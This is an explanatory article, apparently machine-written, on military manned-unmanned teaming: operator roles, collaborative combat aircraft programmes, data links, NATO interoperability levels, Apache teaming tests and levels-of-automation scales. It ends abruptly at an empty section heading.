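# Manned-unmanned teaming and the role of the human operator

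## What manned-unmanned teaming is and how it developed

Manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) is the use of crewed and uncrewed military vehicles together on one mission, linked by a data connection. An operator in the crewed vehicle, or at a control station that works with it, directs or supervises the uncrewed one. Examples include an attack helicopter working with a reconnaissance drone, a fighter with an uncrewed jet that carries extra missiles for it, and a crewed truck leading a column of driverless trucks. Some manufacturers and air forces call it crewed-uncrewed teaming.

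The US Army Aviation Center gave the standard definition of manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) in a 2013 strategy brief, as the "synchronized employment of soldier, manned and unmanned air and ground vehicles, robotics ..." to give forces a better picture of the situation, make them more lethal and improve their odds of survival. The NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) repeats it in an overview of the subject, alongside a much narrower definition of MUM-T as a standard architecture and protocol for sharing drone imagery across a force. A helicopter that only receives drone video would meet the narrow definition, while the Army's covers nearly any operation that includes a robot. Neither definition specifies who commands whom, so a reader can infer very little about the operator's role from the word "teaming" alone. C. Mark Brinkley, a spokesman for the drone maker General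 Atomics, told Inside Unmanned Systems' *"MUMS" the Word* that his company regards MUM-T as an operational concept more than a specific technology. That seems right, since the same drone can fly either in a team or alone.

The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper flies it from a ground station, perhaps on another continent. This is ordinary remote piloting, and it becomes MUM-T only when a crewed aircraft or vehicle joins the mission and exchanges data with the drone. The ground crew may still do the flying. A swarm, in which many uncrewed vehicles coordinate among themselves, likewise counts as MUM-T only if it has a crewed member, such as a ship or fighter that assigns its tasks. The boundaries of the term are somewhat unclear, and manufacturers have an incentive to apply it broadly.

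### The parts of a team, and one order on its way through them

A team has six parts: the crewed vehicle, the uncrewed vehicle, the data link between them, the interface where the operator gives commands and sees results, the software on board the uncrewed vehicle, and the operating procedures. The procedures are the rules, crew instructions and training that determine how people use the other five parts.

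An older survey of the field in Inside Unmanned Systems describes a virtual demonstration in which Boeing and Northrop Grumman teamed a crewed E-2D, the US Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, with an MQ-25 refuelling drone. Don Gaddis of Boeing called the method a playbook, a list of commands that the crewed aircraft can send, some as simple as "turn here" or "change orbit length".

The operating procedures specify which member of the E-2D crew may redirect the MQ-25 tanker and under what conditions. If the crew wants the tanker to fly a longer orbit, that person selects the command on the interface, and the data link sends it as a short message. The MQ-25's software then leaves the pre-planned mission, calculates the turns for the new orbit and flies them without further instruction. The tanker's new position is sent back over the link and appears on the crew's display. Gaddis considered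 it an advantage that none of this requires speaking on the radio, where an enemy may be listening. The companies also found that existing data links contained many of the commands they needed, so the crew's interface needed very little change.

Any one of the six parts can limit the operator. If the playbook has no command for a manoeuvre, the crew cannot order it, however good the link is. If the procedures reserve a command for the mission commander, nobody else may give it, even if their screen has a button for it. The US Army has treated procedures as part of the capability, though they are easy to overlook because they are not hardware. Army Aviation, a magazine for the branch, describes plans to link helicopter and drone simulators so that crews could practise together, and to build teaming into exercises at the National Training Center.

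### Four roles for the operator

What the operator does falls into four roles.

- **Steering:** the operator directly commands the vehicle's path or manoeuvres. A helicopter crew member turns a drone onto a new heading.
- **Tasking:** the operator sets a goal and the software works out how to reach it. In a trial by Airbus and the German Air Force, a crewed aircraft sent a drone to investigate a threat, and the drone had to keep to air corridors and other limits on the way.
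- **Approving:** the software proposes an action and waits for consent. It suggests which of four drones should inspect a ship, and the pilot accepts.
- **Monitoring:** the software acts by itself while the operator watches and may intervene. Driverless trucks follow a crewed lead truck and react to pedestrians on their own, with a soldier keeping an eye on them.

Public debate mostly uses three broader categories. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person does something, "on the loop" if the person can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can affect it in time. An operator who steers or approves is in the loop, and one who monitors is on the loop. Tasking is harder to classify because the operator is in the loop for the goal but at most on the loop for what the software does to reach it. An operator who monitors can also drop out of the loop without anyone changing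 a setting, if the link fails or the event ends before a person could notice it and react.

People also use the loop terms for different things. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Greenawalt, who led drone work for a US Army modernisation team, told Inside Unmanned Systems that the Army's drone workload was mostly "in the loop" and that the goal was "on the loop". He was talking about data, not weapons. By "in the loop" he meant that people sort through whatever the drones send, and by "on the loop" that software sorts it and passes on the minimum a commander needs.

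An operator can hold several roles at once because each role applies to a function, not to the whole vehicle. For example, a fighter pilot with one uncrewed wingman may only monitor its flight path, but task its radar to search a sector and have to approve each use of its missiles. A minute later, the pilot may steer the wingman away from another aircraft and leave the radar to the software. A ground robot may reverse this split, driving itself along a road while a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control. Both vehicles can accurately be called "semi-autonomous", but it is more useful to specify separately who or what controls navigation, sensors and weapons.

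### From video in the cockpit to uncrewed wingmen

Before the US Army had drones for scouting, its attack helicopters flew missions with the OH-58 Kiowa, a small crewed reconnaissance helicopter, according to the Williams Foundation (2017), an Australian air power think tank. In 2003 the Army moved its drones from the Military Intelligence branch to Aviation. Their mission then shifted from strategic surveillance to scouting, which was the Kiowa's job, according to *Identifying Critical Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills for Unmanned Aircraft System Operators*, an Army training study.

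At first, helicopter crews only watched video from drones. Shephard Media's *MUSIC 2011 highlights manned-unmanned teaming* reports on an exercise at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where Apache attack helicopters and Kiowas showed this video on a cockpit display. Colonel Shane Openshaw, the Apache project manager, called this a prototype; the next step was to encrypt the video and connect it with the helicopter's weapons and sensors. Army News Service (2014) reported from an aviation conference that newer AH-64E Apaches, teamed with Gray Eagle and Shadow drones, were increasingly flying the armed scout missions that Kiowas had flown. AH-64E crews could also take control of a drone's sensors and navigation, the fourth level on NATO's five-level scale of interoperability.

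This gave a helicopter crew a real steering role. JAPCC points out that a crew that controls the camera itself does not have to ask a third party to point it, so there are fewer chances to misidentify a target or be hindered by a language barrier. However, someone in a moving helicopter now had to attend to a second aircraft.

The US Navy chose a looser pairing. Defense.info's *Manned and Unmanned Teaming* (2020) describes how the crewed P-8A patrol aircraft and the uncrewed MQ-4C Triton share information with each other and the rest of the fleet. The pairing mainly combines two sets of sensors, and the P-8A crew does not need to pilot the Triton.

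Teaming was harder for fighters because a pilot alone in the cockpit can't hand-fly a second jet through a battle. The idea of a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed combat aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, goes back to the early 2000s, but it depended on software that could fly the aircraft and carry out at least part of the tactics. Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an early loyal wingman, first flew in 2021. In the United States, a program by the company Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 2020. In December 2022, the Air Force flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, with two different AI packages. It gave five companies contracts in January 2024 to develop what it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and cut the field to General Atomics and Anduril that April.

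The operator's role changed along with the machines. In 2011, an Apache crew received pictures from a drone that someone else controlled. An AH-64E crew could steer the drone itself, and a fighter pilot is supposed to assign tasks to drones and let software fly them.

### Programmes in late 2026

The CCA programme is the best documented. On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force announced production contracts for both designs, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (the prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the order is for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, towards a fleet of around 1,000. In September the Air Force added an interim target of 500 aircraft by 2032, which Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*,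 called a step up from its recently stated plans. The figure of 1,000 is older and comes from Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, who assumed two CCAs for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s.

Funding is still well short of what a fleet that size would cost. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion for research and development. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* puts the air vehicle at about $20 million before mission equipment. It also quotes the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, who was still considering whether the second batch should attack ground targets, carry more sensors, or simply cost much less.

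A YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile in July. In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight with high-level commands, as Airforce Technology reported, and on 26 October several CCAs flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics using Shield AI's Hivemind software. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which models. In November, a YFQ-42A launched a missile from its internal bay, and Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) lists both types for an exercise named Emerald Flag in December. Both missile shots were at digital targets, so they tested the launch and the chain of commands behind it much more than combat. A YFQ-42A also crashed shortly after take-off in April, and flights of the type stopped for about six weeks until a software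 fix was ready.

More important for the operator, the Air Force has ordered the aircraft but has not yet chosen the software that will determine a good part of the pilot's job. This software, called mission autonomy, turns a task into tactical decisions and manoeuvres, and the Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force is due to choose one of them in summer 2027.

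Less is publicly known about programmes elsewhere. China showed several uncrewed jets at its parade in September 2025, and one American analyst thought, based on their serial numbers, that air force bases were testing them in small numbers. Some of the larger jets looked to observers like uncrewed fighters for independent missions, which would work in a team only part of the time. In Europe, Britain cancelled its loyal wingman demonstrator in 2022 in favour of less ambitious work, while the Netherlands ordered two American CCAs in April 2026. Airbus has returned to helicopters with HTeaming, a tablet and software that let a crew control drones in flight. Vertical reported that it was due on the market later in 2026.

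The table's American statement on weapons comes from *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July shot.

| Programme | Team | Stage | Public account of the operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CCA | FQ-42A and FQ-44A with crewed fighters | Production contracts; missile and formation tests | U.S. Air Force: a human operator alone decides on weapon release. Air & Space Forces Magazine: the aircraft fly themselves with minimal direction |
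| Australia: MQ-28 Ghost Bat | Uncrewed jet with crewed aircraft | First flight 2021; at least eight built | "Loyal wingman", which suggests tasking but does not settle who approves what |
| China: GJ-11 and newer types | Uncrewed jets with the two-seat J-20 | On parade in 2025; apparently in limited testing | Media concepts show a two-seat J-20 controlling the drones; planned level of autonomy unknown |
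| Turkey: Kızılelma | Uncrewed fighter by Baykar | In development | "AI-capable", a label that leaves the operator's share open |
| Europe: Airbus HTeaming | Drones with helicopters | Release due later in 2026 | Vertical: the helicopter crew controls the drone in flight |
| Estonia: Milrem THeMIS | Ground vehicle with troops and a tethered drone | Demonstrated with Estonian forces | Inside Unmanned Systems: vehicles will do more of their own driving; humans keep the firing decisions |

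In both the American and Estonian accounts, a human decides whether to use weapons, but neither account specifies how much a single decision covers. The Air Force announcement that reserves weapon release for a human also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the service's major weapon programmes, as saying that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". That description would fit a pilot who approves every shot, but it might also fit one who has the very different job of setting the limits beforehand and letting the sequence run.

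### What militaries hope to gain, and the doubts

The first reason for such teams is to reduce the risk to crews. A drone can scout a beach or fly ahead into the range of air defences while the crew stays back. Major Cory Wallace, who led the US Army's robotic combat vehicle effort, described this to Inside Unmanned Systems as no longer having to make contact with the enemy to get information. Defense Daily reports that the US Air Force has recently lost at least 45 Reapers in the Middle East, none with a crew on board. These losses come from ordinary remote piloting, but they show the appeal of keeping crews out of danger. Uncrewed aircraft can still be expensive, and a fully equipped Reaper can cost up to $50 million.

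The second reason is numbers. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, listed reach, survivability and mass when he announced the June contracts. Mass here means more aircraft and missiles in the air than the service could afford with crewed fighters alone. The Air Force wants each CCA to cost no more than a third as much as an F-35.

The third is sensor reach. With a drone ahead of it, a helicopter crew can study the target and the terrain before flying near them. Uncrewed aircraft can also serve as weapons carriers, decoys, radar jammers and carriers of supplies for rescue missions, according to JAPCC.

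Most of these claims come from the officers who run the programmes and the companies that sell the equipment. They are plausible, but the 2026 tests don't yet show that a mixed formation survives or fights better than crewed aircraft of the same total cost. A shot at a digital target also doesn't test how the team performs when an opponent interferes with it.

Such an opponent would probably start with the data link. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argued in 2025 that uncrewed wingmen make it affordable to field more aircraft but rely on links that an enemy can disrupt with electronic warfare, so large crewed aircraft that can operate independently keep their value. People inside the programmes don't really dispute this weakness. Wallace himself named the network as one of the main challenges, because it has to resist jamming and intrusion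 while carrying enough data for assured control. Other doubts are that the crew's workload may grow faster than its understanding of the battle, and that systems NATO countries buy separately lack common interfaces.

Wallace proposed autonomy as the answer to the network problem. A vehicle that needs fewer commands to get from one point to another depends less on the link and gives an enemy less to jam. This is sound engineering, but it also means the operator steers the vehicle less. As a team gets better at coping with a poor connection, its operator has to rely more on tasks given in advance and on software that carries them out unwatched.

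## The data link and what it lets the crew control

The data link connects a radio terminal in the uncrewed vehicle to one at the operator's control station, which may be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. NATO's STANAG 4586 standardizes the messages between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft so that one country's station can work with another country's drone. What a crew can see and command depends on which of these messages its station can receive and send, and on how well the link carries them.

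### What travels in each direction

The vehicle sends back sensor data, mostly video and radar images, with metadata such as the time and place of each image. It also reports its position and status, such as its fuel and any faults. The crew can send it sensor commands (zoom, focus, camera angle), route commands and tasks. A route in STANAG 4586 is a list of waypoints, each with a latitude, a longitude and usually an altitude, plus commands for systems such as lights and de-icing.

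Video can need millions of bits per second, whereas a waypoint is three numbers. A link too weak for video may therefore still carry commands, and the crew could redirect a drone without seeing its video.

To steer the aircraft, the operator must continually send corrections and watch the results. The operator can assign a task such as searching a valley in one short message if the onboard software can turn it into a route. STANAG 4586 also assigns the most time-critical control to a vehicle-specific module rather than the operator's console. This module translates the standard messages into those of a particular aircraft.

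Crewed aircraft usually also belong to wider networks. Newer Apache attack helicopters exchange target positions over Link 16, a military network for short, standardised messages. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses new weapons independently of the services, tested this in a two-week trial in Florida. DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) gives a message completion rate of 95 percent, so about one message in twenty failed, although the testers considered the network a success.

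### Line-of-sight and satellite links

The US Army's Gray Eagle, a drone that can carry four Hellfire missiles, can use a line-of-sight or satellite link, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *U.S. Army Gray Eagle UAS Completes Initial Operational Testing and Evaluation* (2013).

A line-of-sight link runs directly from one antenna to the other, so hills and the curve of the Earth can block it. Over flat ground, the longest distance it can cover is roughly

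d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. In the 2012 test that DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* (2012) describes, Gray Eagles routinely flew between 8,000 and 13,000 feet. For a drone at 8,000 feet (about 2,440 metres) and a helicopter at 30 metres, the formula gives about 225 kilometres. In practice, transmitter power, antennas and terrain often set a lower limit. A helicopter that hides from enemy radar behind a hill may also lose its drone.

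A satellite link goes over these obstacles but takes a longer path. A radio signal covers 50 kilometres in less than a thousandth of a second. Through a geostationary satellite, almost 36,000 kilometres up, a command takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the drone, and the picture showing its effect takes at least as long to come back. During this round trip of about half a second, a jet flying at 250 metres per second travels about 120 metres. The delay is a serious handicap for steering by hand but hardly matters for sending a new waypoint. Low satellites reduce it a lot. One that is 1,000 kilometres up and directly overhead adds less than a hundredth of a second each way. Encryption, video compression and routing add further delay on any link.

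Capacity usually favours the direct link too, because many users share a satellite and the drone has to reach it with a small antenna.

Jamming is harder to compare. A jammer drowns out the wanted signal at the receiver, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the crew's transmitter are equally powerful and the receiving antenna favours neither, then

jamming ÷ signal = (distance to the crew ÷ distance to the jammer)²

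Suppose a drone flies 50 kilometres ahead of its helicopter and comes within 10 kilometres of a jammer. At the drone, the jamming is 25 times as strong as the crew's commands. At the helicopter, 60 kilometres from the jammer, the jamming is only about 0.7 times as strong as the drone's video signal. Video needs a stronger signal than commands do, so the two links differ less in practice than these ratios suggest, but the crew might well keep receiving pictures from a drone it can no longer command. The drone's behaviour then depends on how its software handles a lost link.

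Directional antennas help against jamming because they receive mostly from the direction they point. A satellite antenna on top of a drone points away from jammers on the ground, but an enemy can also jam the satellite from anywhere in the area it serves, perhaps far from the fighting. A constellation of many satellites in low orbit makes this harder, since the link keeps moving from one satellite to the next. Militaries publish little about how much jamming their links withstand, so any general ranking of the links is somewhat speculative.

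*GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with MQ-20 Avenger*, General Atomics' account on AviationPros, describes a 2026 demonstration of a low-orbit satellite link with the MQ-20, a jet drone that stands in for a CCA. A pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send commands to the MQ-20 in flight. The drone's autonomy software accepted the commands, and the drone carried out tactical manoeuvres and adjusted its waypoints. It also sent back tracks from ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions.

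If the manufacturer, General Atomics, is right, a fighter pilot can direct a drone far beyond the horizon. But the pilot in the demonstration did not have to fly at the same time, and the company mentions no jamming and gives no figures for the link's delay or capacity. The commands could also tolerate some delay, so the demonstration supports tasking by satellite much more than steering.

### NATO's five levels of interoperability

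STANAG 4586 describes a control station's access to a drone with five levels of interoperability (LOI).

- **Level 1:** The crew receives the drone's pictures and metadata indirectly, through another station. It has no control over the drone.
- **Level 2:** The crew receives the same material directly from the drone, which requires a compatible radio terminal. It still cannot send commands.
- **Level 3:** The crew controls and monitors the payload. This usually means that it can point and zoom the camera and see how the sensor is working. NATO's definition of a payload also includes weapons and even pamphlets.
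- **Level 4:** The crew controls and monitors the aircraft itself, except for launch and recovery. It sees the drone's position and status and can change its route.
- **Level 5:** The crew controls and monitors launch and recovery. On a drone with automated take-off and landing, this can amount to a single command for each.

Edition 3 of the standard defines the levels as independent of one another, but some descriptions treat them as cumulative. In FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, an undated slide, each level from the third upwards includes the one below it. Under Edition 3, a cockpit can have Level 3 for the camera while a ground station keeps Level 4 for the aircraft, or the other way round. A designer can also restrict Levels 3 to 5 to "control only" or "monitor only". With monitor-only Level 4, a crew would see where the drone is going but could not change it.

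Other accounts also use the cumulative meaning. In DOT&E's *Apache Block III (AB3) Upgrade*, for instance, Level 3 includes both the video feed and control of the sensor. A reader who sees "Level 4" in a programme description should therefore check whether it includes control of the payload.

### The Apache

The Apache has a pilot and a copilot-gunner, and the gunner usually handles the drone. How much the gunner can do depends on the version of the helicopter. The AH-64D Block II has Level 2. It receives video directly from drones and can pass it on to other Apaches and to troops on the ground (Van Riper, *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability*, 2014). The Block III, which the Army later renamed the AH-64E, added Levels 3 and 4 through a two-way link in a doughnut-shaped housing above the rotor. DOT&E's *AH-64E Apache* lists what later versions added.

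| Version | Levels | Main change for teaming |
|---|---|---|
| AH-64D Block II | 2 | Direct video from drones |
| AH-64E Version 1 (tested 2012) | 2 to 4 | Control of a drone's sensor and flight path |
| AH-64E Version 4 (tested 2014) | 2 to 4 | Link 16 for sharing target positions |
| AH-64E Version 6 (tested 2019) | 2 to 4 | MUMT-X, a link with more frequency bands and longer range |

With Level 4, an Apache can do much of what a ground station does. Lars Ericsson of the Army's drone office says in Aviation Today's *Proving Payloads* (2012) that "to the Gray Eagle, the Apache is just another ground station." The Army expected the helicopter to control the drone from more than 50 kilometres away. DOT&E's 2014 report adds that crews can use the drone's sensor to locate and store targets and its laser to mark them.

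Not every AH-64E can do this. The link and the Apache's fire control radar use the same place on the mast. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012) reports a plan for a battalion of 24 to have nine helicopters with the link, nine with the radar and six with neither. TWZ's *This Is What The AH-64 Apache's New Extended Rotor Mast Does* reports a later plan to put MUMT-X on 15 of the 24. So although the AH-64E supports Level 4 as a type, the helicopter flying a given mission may not.

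### Passing control to the cockpit and back

In STANAG 4586, a handover means that one station passes control of the aircraft, the payload or both to another, or transfers control of the data link. These types of control are separate, so a ground station can give a helicopter crew control of the camera while keeping control of the aircraft.

Before take-off, the units operating an Apache and a Gray Eagle or Shadow (a smaller Army drone) agree on the technical details that let their radios and software work together. A ground crew launches the drone. In flight, the helicopter's terminal connects to the drone's, and the ground station then passes control to the cockpit. The copilot-gunner can now point the sensor and redirect the drone. The cockpit must hand control back the same way before the drone lands, because the Apache does not have Level 5.

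The ground operator stays involved after handing over control. The Army tested the arrangement in 2014 with an AH-64E, first with all the aircraft on the ground and then in flight at different speeds and heights. In the U.S. Army's *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming* (2014), Sean Gilpin of the Apache office says the ground station passes "supervised control" and calls its operator a third crew member for the Apache. He does not specify whether that operator could overrule the gunner or only give advice. Either way, two people in different places share the operator's job. If the gunner steers and the ground operator monitors, saying only that "the Apache had control" omits the ground operator's role.

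Launching drones from the helicopter itself would make the first handover unnecessary. Daniels (2026) reports in *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* that an AH-64E launched an Altius 700 drone on 26 February 2026, less than six months after the Army set the requirement. The launch was an experiment, and Daniels, who manages the Apache modernisation office, doesn't describe how the crew commanded the drone afterwards.

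### What tests of Apache teaming found

Early tests were encouraging. Boeing (2009) announced that the crew of a prototype achieved Level 4 over the Arizona desert on 8 June, and Army Technology adds that the crew changed the drone's airspeed and altitude. DOT&E reported that in an Army user test that November, two Apaches and a stand-in for a drone completed nine of 12 missions.

*AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) reports an Army Research Laboratory study in which ten Apache pilots flew simulated escort missions with access to a drone at Levels 2 to 4. The pilots said the drone added to their overall work but made it easier to find and engage targets. Their workload ratings stayed within the Army's limit. The sample was small, and all ten pilots had just had two days of training on the same type of mission.

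In the 2012 operational test in California, Apaches flew with a Gray Eagle unit and with a crewed OH-58 helicopter that stood in for a drone. Officers told AIN that copilot-gunners could easily control the drone but that the tactics needed more work. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Bailey, who managed the Apache Block III, wasn't sure the Army would ever want its helicopter crews to control smaller drones. The Gray Eagle's test report also recommended more work on teaming, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2013).

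Some of the most useful results required little control of the drone. Van Riper reports that in a 2013 test, a Gray Eagle sent video to an Apache more than 100 kilometres away, and the Apache's crew used it to direct artillery onto a target without leaving their assembly area. Level 2 is enough for this if someone else points the camera. Van Riper also describes crews who calculated where to aim using a drone's sensor instead of their own, which requires Level 3. He managed the Apache's sensors for the Army, so he had an interest in their success.

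The most critical assessment comes from the tests of Version 6 in spring 2019. DOT&E's *AH-64E* calls teaming "limited" for both Version 4 and Version 6 units. Sharing video and control required exacting preparation across several organisations, and the testers considered the cockpit interfaces, procedures and documentation immature. The tests did not show the advantages of MUMT-X, which worked no better than the older MUMT-2 even when crews got a connection. Van Riper describes MUMT-2 as a Level 2 system. Other parts of the upgrade did well in the same tests, and pilots found Version 6 easier to use overall.

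This is a reason to be cautious about TWZ's account of the same equipment, which says MUMT-X lets a crew control several drones at once, even from dozens of miles away. Even if the hardware can do this, it can be of little use to a crew that can't set up the connection. TWZ wrote later, though, and the Army may have fixed much of what went wrong in 2019.

Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, says in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* that replacing the Kiowa scout helicopter with Shadow drones "did not drive the integration and interoperability we need". He also objects to filling the cockpit with tablets and data feeds. He says a Kiowa crew knew what the Apache needed and did not call every two seconds, and he wants drones that behave more like that crew and send less traffic to the cockpit.

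Boeing's *AH-64 Apache* (2026) is more positive and says the next upgrade, Version 6.5, will make the helicopter "the quarterback of the battlefield". A Boeing manager told Defense Daily that the upgrade reduces the number of button presses needed for teaming. That would address one of the tester's complaints, but would not by itself simplify coordination before a mission.

### What the levels leave out

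The five levels describe which functions a crew can access, not how much the crew uses them. A gunner with Level 4 control might steer the drone by changing its course every few seconds, or set one waypoint and mostly monitor the drone for an hour. An outsider could tell the difference from the messages on the link, if they could obtain them.

STANAG 4586 states that it does not define the concept of operations, which is the plan for who uses the drone, how and for what, or how skilled an operator has to be. NATO (2017) repeats both points in AEP-84, the successor to the standard's technical part. For Levels 3 to 5, the standard assumes that this plan lets a unit other than the one that owns the drone operate it, but each country has to write the plan.

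The levels are also vague about weapons, so a level alone isn't enough to tell whether a crew can fire them. Because a payload can be a missile, Level 3 might include firing it. AIN wrote in 2012 that the Apache's link gave Level 3 control of a drone's "sensors and weapons", but two years later the Army still described firing a drone's weapons from the Apache as a future plan.

A level also does not indicate how many drones the crew has. The US Army's interoperability profiles, its own detailed specifications for drone links and messages, cover this more directly. U.S. Army (2026) lists two active sets, both of which build on STANAG 4586.

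| | Block I | Block III |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and functions covered | Fleet capabilities from about 2006 to 2024 | Current and emerging capabilities, including collaborative and autonomous behaviours |
| Links | Standard Common Data Link | Adds a bandwidth-efficient version, other digital links and satellite links |
| Handover | Standard STANAG 4586 basis | Expanded so that one station can interact with many vehicles at once |
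| Sensor data | Video, still images and radar | Adds larger video formats, targeting metadata and detection of moving targets in video |

Under Block III, a station can work with several drones at once, without releasing one before it takes the next. But the operator has no more time or attention than before. One person cannot steer six drones by hand, so the extra access is useful only if the crew can give each drone, or the whole group, a task and leave the flying to software. Whether they can do that depends on the commands the cockpit interface offers.

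## How the crew gives commands, from steering to monitoring

A crew can command a drone only through the controls in the cockpit. These might be a dial for the drone's heading, a map for placing waypoints, a menu of tasks, or a button to accept what the software proposes. Each control leaves a different share of the work to the software. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to rate that share on numerical scales, which people still use to describe military drones.

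### The ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It runs from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. The middle column below paraphrases a later version from *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini for the US Army Research Laboratory. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a team must choose one of four drones to inspect a ship.

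| Level | Division of work | Choosing a drone to inspect the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The pilot studies the map, picks a drone and sends it |
| 2 | The computer offers all the alternatives | It lists all four drones |
| 3 | The computer narrows the choice to a few | It lists the two nearest drones |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | It recommends drone 2 |
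| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends drone 2 once the pilot presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends drone 2 after ten seconds unless the pilot presses "cancel" |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary | It sends drone 2 and displays a message |
| 8 | The computer informs the person only if asked | It sends drone 2, and the pilot can look up which one went |
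| 9 | The computer informs the person only if it decides to | It sends drone 2 and displays a message only if its rules rate the change as important |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | It sends drone 2, and the pilot cannot affect this |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most in a cockpit. If the pilot does nothing, the drone stays where it is at level 5 but leaves at level 6. A pilot busy dodging a missile therefore refuses the proposal at level 5 and accepts it at level 6, perhaps without having read it.

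At levels 1 to 4, the operator makes the decision. At level 5 the operator approves, and at levels 6 to 9 the operator monitors, although there may be very little to watch at levels 8 and 9. Tasking has no level of its own. For example, an operator who tells a drone to search a valley has chosen the valley at level 1 and left the route, speed and camera angle to the software at level 7 or higher.

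### Four ratings instead of one

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by splitting a job into four stages and rating each one separately. For a fighter pilot with an uncrewed wingman, the stages might look like this:

- **Information acquisition** is the collection of data. Either the pilot points the wingman's radar or the radar searches by itself.
- **Information analysis** means working out what the data show. The software might merge several radar returns into one aircraft and label it hostile.
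- **Decision and action selection** is the choice of what to do, such as which aircraft to intercept. The ten levels in the table apply to this stage.
- **Action implementation** means carrying out the choice, in this case flying the intercept.

This shows differences that a single number would not show. Suppose two wingmen each propose an aircraft to intercept and wait for the pilot's approval, which puts both at level 5. The first wingman's pilot sees all 12 aircraft that the radar has found. The second wingman's pilot sees only two, because the software has removed ten that it classified as harmless, and the pilot can't question classifications that aren't displayed. The second wingman has much more automation in the analysis stage, which affects how well the pilot's approval works as a check.

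### The objection to levels, and the reply

Critics argue that describing a system by one level of autonomy, or even a set of four, leaves out too much. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense on technology, recommended in 2012 that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. The board argued that the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together, and that the best division of labour depends on the function and the phase of the mission.

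Sheridan's later work supports the point about phases. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a supervisor plans a job, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if needed, and learns from the result before planning the next job. These roles can repeat many times in one flight. An operator who spends two minutes setting up a search, 20 minutes watching it and 30 seconds steering the drone out of trouble has worked at several levels, and an average of those levels would not accurately describe any of the three periods.

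Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, add that a system with one fixed level can't adapt when conditions change, and they associate such systems with complacency and a gradual loss of skill. They also distinguish automation, which is what a machine can do, from autonomy, which is the freedom people give it. A drone may be able to choose its own route even though the unit's procedures require a person to approve every change. Manufacturers who advertise a high level usually mean what the machine can do, but the operator's role depends on how much freedom the machine is given.

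Hussein and Abbass describe three arrangements for changing the level in flight. In an adaptable system, the human changes it, which adds to the human's work. In an adaptive system, the software changes it based on its own estimate of the situation, so the human gives up some authority. A mixed-initiative system combines the two, for example by letting the software change the level only when time is very short.

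The mixed arrangement seems sensible for air combat, but it makes the pilot's role harder to describe. For example, a wingman might need the pilot's approval for every route change, except that it evades by itself when a missile is a few seconds away. Saying that the pilot approves route changes would then be accurate for almost the whole flight, but not for the seconds in which the aircraft might be lost.

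Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and Wickens each made a good case for the scales in 2018, arguing that a designer must still decide how much of each function to automate and needs a way to express that decision. The degree of automation also affects people in fairly regular ways. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. The researchers would have had trouble finding this without rating those two stages separately. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Manzey and others in which people who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual control.

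Each side is right about a different use of the scales. A level is informative when it describes one function at one stage and one moment, such as choosing a drone to inspect a ship, but it is as vague as "semi-autonomous" when it describes an entire aircraft.

### Five forms of command

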